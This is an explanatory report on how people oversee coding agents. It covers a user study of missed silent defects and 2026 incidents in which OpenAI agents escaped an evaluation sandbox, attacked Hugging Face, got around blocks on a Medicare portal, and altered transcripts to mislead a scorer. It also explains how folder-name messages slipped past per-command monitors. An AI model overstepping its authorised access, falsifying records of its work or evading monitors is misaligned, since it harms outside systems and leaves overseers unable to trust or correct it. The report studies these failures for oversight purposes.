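People who supervise coding agents can usually observe the outcome by running the program themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills used this opportunity. Each participant completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first program was correct in one task, visibly faulty (it failed the checks that came with the task) in another, and silently faulty (it passed them) in the third. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent before submitting the program.

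Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Half of the programs that initially passed the checks in this study were faulty, so a participant who knew the design would have put the chance of a defect at one half.

Most participants went beyond the supplied checks, but many of their attempts to find the defect failed at a later stage.

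| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

In one task, the program had to calculate a member's balance from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this. If a participant enters a charge of 40 and a refund of 40, the balance should be 0, but the faulty program gives 40. In the formal models, choosing a test means choosing an observation function. A test without a refund gives the same signal whether the program is right or wrong,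 so running more such tests gives no further information. Five participants ran tests that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what the output meant.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make additional checks (92% and 91%), but their checks led them to the defect more often. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three programs turned out, which may have taught them what to look for. But every participant saw these results, so practice could also explain the improvement. Their confidence matched their success no better in the second round.

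A visible failure may also have made participants briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. Python skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

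The tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and some participants thought the stakes were too low to deserve much effort. The results also depend on the choice of defects, since participants fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another. Dissanayake and colleagues cite other 2026 research in which programmers overestimated their ability to tell correct AI-generated work from incorrect work.

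### Agents that left their authorised scope

In OpenAI's incidents, the omitted attribute was staying within authorised scope, which means using only the systems and information the agent has permission to use. Applying the formal models to these incidents is this report's own interpretation, not a finding of OpenAI's or METR's investigations.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software through a service called Artifactory. OpenAI had left off several of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they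 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them.

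The proxy was the evaluation's score. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about the evaluation online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

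Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's favourable results assume an efficient agent, but these agents went far out of scope and gained nothing, because they misunderstood the proxy they were pursuing. An overseer who knew exactly how the scorer worked would have had no reason to expect the attack.

The agents could also name the omitted attribute themselves. One described the attack in its written reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on, while some others refused to take part.

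Some agents also altered the record of their own work because they thought the scorer would read it. They made transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These agents had begun to interfere with the measurements as well as the task, which Wang and Huang conjecture capable agents will do.

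METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onwards, and relied on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the deletions did not affect its conclusions, but also that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

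An earlier incident became known only after this one. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. An answer about medical spending can look the same whether its figures come from a public page or from blocked files, so someone who judged only the agent's answers might never have noticed the unauthorised access.

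### From the act to the developer's knowledge

The table compares the date of each act with the date by which OpenAI understood what had happened. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

| Act | Date in 2026 | When OpenAI understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board on Artifactory | 12 May | One team saw activity in late May, but the leaders of incident response were still unaware on 5 July | Over 7 weeks for the leaders |
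| An agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 8 weeks |
| Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | 19 July | 19–20 July | About a day |

In the formal models, the overseer who sees the state also revises the objective. At OpenAI, however, the team that first noticed the message board was not responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, for example, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Like the five participants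 who misread their own tests, they had the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

OpenAI also needed someone else's records to connect its agents with the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that the company had already cancelled.

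By then, stopping the agents could no longer protect Hugging Face. Knowing sooner would still have helped, because the agents spent 13 to 19 July breaking into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI detected the last stage of that intrusion within about a day, since it was monitoring activity on its own accounts. Detection took much longer when the agents' actions affected someone else's systems.

The delay in the Medicare case continued after OpenAI had found the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. They show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the access, by emailing an address for tips from the public. Staff at the responsible agency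 saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. The government had not noticed the access on its own. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why.

The review shows that developers can find an omitted attribute long after the event if they keep transcripts of what their agents did. Like hindsight feedback, this gives them better information for training the next model, but it does not help the owner of a system that an agent has already entered.

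### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write while working out what to do. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, use tools in training or evaluation. For the newer Astra models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools.

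The monitors examine reasoning, actions and sequences of actions, which can reveal something that no single action does. In July, the agents wrote messages as folder names. The permissions they needed to install software also let them create folders. A monitor that looked at one command at a time would see an agent creating a folder, while the full sequence shows agents asking one another for help. The separate commands are therefore a garbling of the full record.

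An agent's written reasoning can also show why it created the folder. The reasoning was informative in this case because the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer. Even when their transcripts showed a false command, their reasoning could reveal the plan behind it.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the incident isn't an independent test of them. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June didn't. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The hospital manager, by contrast, acted only when the expected harm was high enough.

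A monitor that raises one false alarm in every million runs would raise 1,000 in a billion runs, and staff might begin to treat alerts as routine, as the warehouse operator treated the robot's requests. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt them less often but miss more real problems.

OpenAI is also restricting its agents' access to networks and isolating them from one another more strictly, so that less depends on seeing what they did. In a test it created after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. METR wants companies to go further and keep systematic logs of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents,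 or at least review the investigations, and to ask how training gave rise to the agents' motives.

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the agent writes down what matters. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and it is extending its use of rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. If those rewards depend on the written reasoning, the agent may learn to leave out whatever lowers them, even if its behaviour doesn't change. The written reasoning would then be unreliable, like a readmission log kept by hospital staff whose bonus depends on it.
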